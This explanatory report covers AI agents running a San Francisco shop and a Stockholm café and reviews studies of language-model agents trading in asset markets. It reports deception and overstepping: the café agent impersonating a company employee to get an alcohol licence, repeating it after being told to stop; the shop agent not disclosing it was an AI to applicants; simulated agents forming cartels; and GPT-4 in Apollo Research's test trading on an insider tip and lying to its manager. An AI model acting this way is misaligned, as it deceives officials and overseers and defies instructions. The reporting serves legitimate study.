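In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses. One is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. The other is a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini and began with about $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

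Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, that this was unlikely, and they were right. Bloomberg reported a loss of about $13,000 soon after the opening, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. In September, a reporter from the local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found that $60,000 of the original money was left and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

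The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the balance. Rent is $7,500 a month, and Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) gives the clerks' pay as $22 to $24 an hour. Five months' rent and wages for two full-time clerks would come to roughly $76,000, almost twice that fall. The shop made few sales to offset these costs, so the balance probably excludes some of them.

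The café started better, with revenue of over $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona also made inventive deals, selling one customer 300 prepaid coffees for $952 and charging a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. But by May, sales since the opening had reached only about $5,700, and Mona had spent over $16,000, much of it on one-time setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

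Both agents bought badly. Luna kept ordering candles, and it put 1,000 toilet seat covers meant for the staff bathroom on sale in the shop. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with two baristas. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context, because Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it. This could explain repeated purchases, but probably not the 120 eggs that Willison (2026) mentions in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The café has no stove. When the staff told Mona this, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

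Humans do more in these businesses than the phrase "AI-run" implies. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks a human "Board" for help when tools fail or strategy is unclear. The clerk Felix Carson told *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost runs the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended, though he also called Luna a decent manager that is flexible about time off.

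Andon Labs formally employs the store's staff, and Fortune (2026) reports that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Spider's Web reports that they don't have health insurance and that Luna's scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna did not always tell applicants during job interviews that it was an AI. In Stockholm, Mona messages its baristas at all hours.

Luna also relied on people when it first dismissed an employee, in August. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months, but had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. This lapse at least partly explains the delay. Andon Labs told Luna to find the policy in its memory and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal,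 and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing Andon Labs. The SFGate reporter thought the experiment could not produce proper results. The lack of a comparison store is a problem, since a new gift shop with a human manager might also lose money on the same street. But the bad orders, the forgotten policy and the scheduling errors are informative even without that comparison.

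### Kind shopkeepers and ruthless traders

Claudius, which sold to real people, gave stock away to anyone who asked, while several agents in Vending-Bench, which simulates customers, refused refunds and formed cartels. The two settings differ in too many other ways to conclude that models are kinder to real people than to simulated ones.

The models come from different generations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 made most of the giveaways, all in 2025, while the worst conduct in the simulations came from Claude Opus 4.6 and later models in 2026. Developers may have made newer models less eager to please, or trained them on more tasks that reward a good score.

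The instructions differ too. Agents in Vending-Bench were told to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, whereas Andon Labs asked Mona to be friendly as well as profitable. If Mona is generous to a customer, it may simply be following its prompt.

The real and simulated shops also gave agents different opportunities. Claudius chatted with its customers much as an assistant talks to its users, which is what its training prepared it for. In the original Vending-Bench, a formula determined sales, so no customer could ask for a discount. Much of the ruthlessness in later simulations was directed at suppliers and rival sellers. Claudius had no rival agents, and Andon Labs played its wholesaler.

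There are exceptions in both settings. GPT-5.5 paid every refund in a simulation, and Mona, an agent running a real cafe, deceived officials. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, then did so again after the company told it to stop.

Luna is a useful intermediate case because it is a 2026 Claude model with real customers and a plain instruction to make a profit. It charges $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios, so it is unlikely to be losing money mainly because it is too generous to customers. A more obvious problem is that few people come in, and those who do find little they want to buy. Nobody has reported a campaign to talk Luna into discounts, as happened with Claudius, so it is unclear whether the newer model would resist one.

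## Agents trading in asset markets

Luna's losses are hard to judge without a similar shop nearby for comparison. Financial markets make such comparisons easy, because anyone can calculate what an investor would have earned by buying and holding the same shares. Researchers can also invent an asset whose value they know exactly and compare its price with that value. Tran and Yu's trading market, by contrast, had a benchmark for the size of orders. But trading profits depend heavily on luck, so a good result is weaker evidence of a trader's skill than a year of good sales is of a shopkeeper's.

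### What a share is worth

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a standard experiment in which people are known to create bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In every period a share pays a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back each share for 14. The fundamental value of a share, which is what its future payments are worth today, is the average dividend divided by the interest rate:

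$$\frac{0.70}{0.05} = 14$$

At that price a trader should be indifferent between the two, because 14 in cash also earns 0.70 per period.

Suppose the price rises to 20. A trader who keeps 20 in cash has 21 a period later. A trader who buys a share receives 0.70 on average, so they must sell it for at least 20.30 to do as well. Buying at 20 makes sense only for someone who expects another trader to pay even more. In the final period nobody will, since the share is then worth only its last dividend plus 14. A bubble occurs when the price rises far above the fundamental value, usually before a crash.

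We would expect a price near 14 from profit-seekers who believe that everyone else is calculating the same value. But a price of 20 doesn't prove that any particular trader is foolish, because a trader who wants only money may still join a bubble, hoping to sell before it bursts.

### Whether models create bubbles

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own profit. They also ran 19 markets with people. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated from their squared errors.

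| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

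Henning and colleagues classify Mistral Large, Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 as closest to human traders, but only the shape of the price curve is similar. Even GPT-3.5's error was about a quarter of the human traders' error. The Gemini agents made a different mistake by letting the price stay below 14, even though a share bought for less than that is a bargain on average. Competent profit-seekers would have bought shares until the price recovered.

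The researchers then put four agents of each model into one market and ran it three times. The price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the other. On average, the models finished with between 669 (Grok-2) and 690 (Mistral Large). An agent that never traded would have ended with about 674, assuming average dividends and interest on them, so even Mistral Large gained little by trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had priced the share most accurately when trading only with copies of themselves, but they came third and fifth in the mixed market, so knowing a share's value is evidently not enough to profit from traders who misjudge it.

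These models date from 2024 or earlier. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 mostly newer ones and found much larger differences. Their experiment, like the laboratory forecasting markets mentioned earlier, asks agents to predict prices instead of placing orders. Six agents each forecast the next period's price, and the program calculates the current price as

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

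where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate. The fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, it is about 98, so an optimistic forecast nearly comes true. The agents earn up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they are off by more than 7. They don't earn trading profits, so the experiment tests how they pursue a score, not how they manage a portfolio.

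Four models (o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) produced a bubble in every run, with prices reaching at least five times the fundamental value. Qwen3-32B produced bubbles in 40% of its runs, and people produced them in five of six markets. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout, and GPT-5 Mini's forecasts stayed very close to 60. The remaining models produced no bubbles, though many of their forecasts were biased.

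Qwen3-14B agents formed bubbles with reasoning switched on but not with it off, so more reasoning didn't simply make agents more accurate. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when agents can extrapolate a trend but are not quite capable enough to settle on the fundamental value.

A stable model can also start to speculate when it trades with different models. One Gemini 3 Flash agent, placed with five Qwen3-14B agents, began by forecasting 60. After this earned little, it switched to predicting the others' forecasts. It averaged 536 points per period, more than the Qwen agents, and made the bubbles shorter and sharper. When GPT-5 Mini took Gemini's place, it also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously. It averaged 320 points and dampened the swings. A bubble appeared in about half of 50 runs with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own.

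Gemini 3 Flash changed its forecasts when they stopped raising its score, which is good evidence that it was pursuing the score, since a fixed forecast of 60 would have looked more rational to an outside observer. Its behaviour also suggests that testing a trading agent only against copies of itself can mislead. Similarly, Fish and colleagues' two pricing prompts ranked differently when agents using them competed with each other than when each agent faced a copy of itself.

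### Traders with an assigned strategy

An operator can also tell an agent how to trade. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave GPT-4o agents short descriptions of the type of trader to be. One described a value investor, who buys undervalued assets and sells overvalued ones. Others described trend followers, constant optimists, and market makers, who offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. Eight agents traded a share with an expected dividend of $1.40. At an interest rate of 5%, its fundamental value was $28.

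The agents mostly did what their descriptions implied. When Lopez-Lira varied the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the fundamental value, value investors bought at low prices and sold at high ones. Trend-followers responded less to value and more to recent prices. He reports that agents kept to their strategies even when they lost money, and concludes that language models follow instructions and "do not inherently optimize for profit maximization".

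The experiment doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. Telling an agent that it is an optimist doesn't tell it to maximise profit, so an optimist that loses money may still be following its instructions. When Henning and colleagues did ask GPT-4o to maximise profit, it kept the price close to the fundamental value. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that the same model will follow either instruction. A firm that wants a profitable trader would therefore be unwise to assume that an agent given a strategy will abandon it once it stops working.

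The roles may also explain an asymmetry in Lopez-Lira's results. A price that started at $14 rose towards $28 within 15 rounds, while one that started at $56 stayed far too high. He suggests that the agents correct undervaluation better than overvaluation. But two of the eight agents in those markets were told to be optimistic, and none were told to be pessimistic.

In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) ran language models through classic experiments in which investors choose between trusting their own information and copying the crowd. The models relied on their own information more than people do, but explicit guidance could lead them to copy the crowd.

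### Profits that a model remembers

A backtest replays old market data day by day and records what a strategy would have earned. Testers only have to hide the later prices from an ordinary program, but a language model may already have read about them. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *StockBench* that GPT-5 could accurately describe how Apple's shares moved in 2021 without searching the web. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites research in which models exactly recalled past prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

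If a tester tells a language model that it is January 2021 and asks whether to buy Apple shares, the model can recall the right answer from its training data and explain it with a plausible analysis of the company's accounts. Its simulated profit may be large, but the operator can't earn it in live trading, because the model has no memory of future prices. Economists call this problem look-ahead bias.

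One way to measure lookahead bias is to compare a model's forecasts for dates before and after its training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B, whose cutoff is December 2023. The model read news headlines and predicted the direction of each company's share price. For dates before the cutoff, each step up in its prediction went with a 0.21% higher next-day return. The study also estimated how likely the model was to remember each period. Higher estimates went with more successful predictions before the cutoff, but in 2024 that relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forecasts of companies' investment spending showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that memory accounts for a meaningful part of the apparent skill, but not that such forecasts are useless.

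Markets may also be harder to predict in some years than in others. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on the same dates, with and without later text in their training data. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. Access to later text raised the ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, but a third family of models showed no such gain. The bias therefore varies too much for a tester to subtract a standard amount from every backtest.

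Some testers instead try to keep the model from recognising the past. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes "blindfolded" tests that hide asset names and dates. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) instead builds a currency portfolio entirely from what the model remembers, as a benchmark for its forecasts. Asking a model what it remembers is useful only if its answers are accurate. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests this by comparing what models claim to know about dated financial facts with what they actually know.

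### Trading on prices the models had not seen

The simplest remedy is to test agents on dates after their training ended, or to have them trade as prices arrive. The table gives the results of three such tests.

| Test | Length | Best return | Worst return | Return from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench, US shares | 82 trading days | 2.5% | −2.8% | 0.4% (buy and hold) |
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 50 trading days | 6.3% | 1.8% | 0% (cash) |
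| LiveTradeBench, prediction markets | 50 trading days | 20.5% | −57.6% | 0% (cash) |
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | 17 days | 22.3% | about −60% | 0% (cash) |

StockBench tested 13 models on a replay of the stock market from March to June 2025, giving each a simulated $100,000 to invest in 20 large American companies. Every morning the agent saw prices, recent news and its holdings, and decided what to buy or sell. Each model had three runs. The comparison portfolio consisted of equal amounts of all 20 stocks, bought on the first day and kept throughout.

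Eight of the 13 models earned more than this portfolio by Chen and colleagues' own figures, although their abstract says that most models struggled to beat it. The largest lead was 2.1 percentage points, or about $2,100, before trading costs, which the simulation left out. All the models lost less than the comparison portfolio at the worst point, which Chen and colleagues credit to risk management. But an agent that kept part of its money in cash would get the same result without judging when to sell.

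LiveTradeBench (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models at live prices from August to October 2025. Each model divided one portfolio between 15 shares and cash, and another between the outcomes of ten questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. All 21 made money on shares, which probably reflects market conditions in those weeks more than the models' skill. The main comparison has no buy-and-hold portfolio, so it doesn't show whether any model did better than it would have by simply holding the shares. Only four models made money on Polymarket. OpenAI's o3 gained 6.0% on shares and lost 54.8% on Polymarket, and across all the models, results in one market were almost unrelated to results in the other.

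To test whether the agents were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns as if each agent had acted on its decisions from several days earlier. This lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but with shares, a two-day delay raised them by 0.03%. They conclude that the agents responded to current information, but the effect for shares is so small that the daily decisions can hardly have mattered.

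The models had recognisable styles that nobody had assigned to them. Llama 4 Scout usually kept more than a fifth of its money in cash, and GPT-5 nearly always kept less than a tenth. These habits are a further reason not to interpret returns as skill, because an agent that holds less cash will usually earn more when prices rise.

Alpha Arena gave each model $10,000 and the same prompts, and left it to trade without human help. Nof1, the research firm that ran the contest, started it on 18 October 2025. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that only the two Chinese models made a profit. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog gives these final balances:

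- Qwen3 Max: $12,231
- DeepSeek: $10,489
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: $5,799
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: $5,445
- Grok 4: $4,208
- GPT-5: $4,126.

Reports of GPT-5's loss differ slightly. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts it at 63%. Together the six models lost about 30% of their money, and an agent that made no trades would have come third.

Another two-week season ended in December 2025. According to ForkLog, Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four of its competitions, while GPT-5.1 came second. The models from xAI and OpenAI had gone from the bottom two places to the top two. The newer models may have been better traders, but such a reversal would often happen in a contest this short without any change in ability. DeepSeek's results also varied. It came second in Alpha Arena's first season, but lost 15.1% in a live test in currency markets,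 the worst result cited in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Qwen gained 9.9% in the same test.

### Why a few weeks are not enough

Imagine an agent that really can beat a buy-and-hold portfolio by an average of 5 percentage points a year, which would make it an outstanding investor. Suppose that its lead typically varies by 10 points from one year to the next. Over *T* years, its expected lead is 5*T* points, but chance typically moves the result by 10√*T* points. For the lead to be twice as large as the typical effect of chance, a common standard of evidence, we need

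$$5T = 2 \times 10\sqrt{T}, \quad \text{so} \quad T = 16 \text{ years}.$$

Over 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, the agent's expected lead is 1 point, while chance typically moves the result by about 4.5 points. If the results follow a bell curve, this outstanding investor is ahead after 50 days about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent with no skill.

A contest with many entrants makes the problem worse because it draws attention to the luckiest one. If 21 agents had equal ability and independent results, the winner would on average finish almost two standard deviations above the mean, which would look impressive for a trader judged alone.

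StockBench ran each model several times, which measures how much the model's own randomness matters but doesn't reduce the effect of luck in the period chosen, since every run uses the same 82 days. Its other results show how large the effect of luck can be. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade five companies, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with 30. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, lost 5.7%, gained 2.5% and lost 0.9%. The choice of companies moved both models' returns by about eight points in the same direction, while the gap between the models was at most 1.1 points. GPT-OSS-120B also went from last place in the falling market of early 2025 to first in the rising market that followed.

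Short tests reveal more about how an agent behaves than about how well it forecasts. An agent that loses 60% of its account in 17 days must have taken enormous risks, even if its forecasts were reasonable. Short tests can also show how much an agent's results vary between runs on identical data. With 20 companies to choose from, GPT-OSS-120B's returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, compared with 1.7 for Kimi K2. This variation is incoherence in Hägele and colleagues' sense, though three runs give only a rough estimate of it.

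In asset markets too, the scaffold can matter more than the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several trading scaffolds with different models in live share and cryptocurrency markets. Agents traded aggressively in some scaffolds and cautiously in others, and changing the model made less difference than changing the scaffold. A contest that gives every model the same scaffold therefore measures how well each model suits that scaffold.

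### The insider tip

These tests give agents public news and prices, so they offer little opportunity to cheat. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, created such an opportunity in 2023 in a simulation where GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an imaginary firm. A manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed much better results, the agent's search for safer trades failed, and a colleague forecast a poor market. The agent then received a message about an unannounced merger. It knew that the firm's management disapproved of trading on such information.

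GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway. In its report to the manager, it gave ordinary market reasons for the purchase and left out the tip. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said it had not, though nobody had told it to lie. The experiment became an early and widely cited example of a model deceiving the person it was working for. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers had designed the situation to encourage misconduct.

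The purchase fits the pursuit of profit, since the tip was the most valuable information the agent had. Concealing the tip fits too, because an honest report might have ended the agent's trading. But the pursuit of profit doesn't explain as easily why GPT-4 misbehaved less often when Apollo removed the sources of pressure. Trading on the merger would have been just as profitable if the agent's company had been doing well, so an agent that cared only about profit would have bought the shares in either case. People in stories, and often in life, cheat when they are desperate. The prompt contained most of the elements of a story about insider trading, and GPT-4 may have continued that story.

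Newer models still sometimes break rules for money, as the auction sellers and vending agents did, but whether they do depends on the model and the offence. Claude Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, but a trading firm could not assume from this that it would also refuse to trade on an insider tip.
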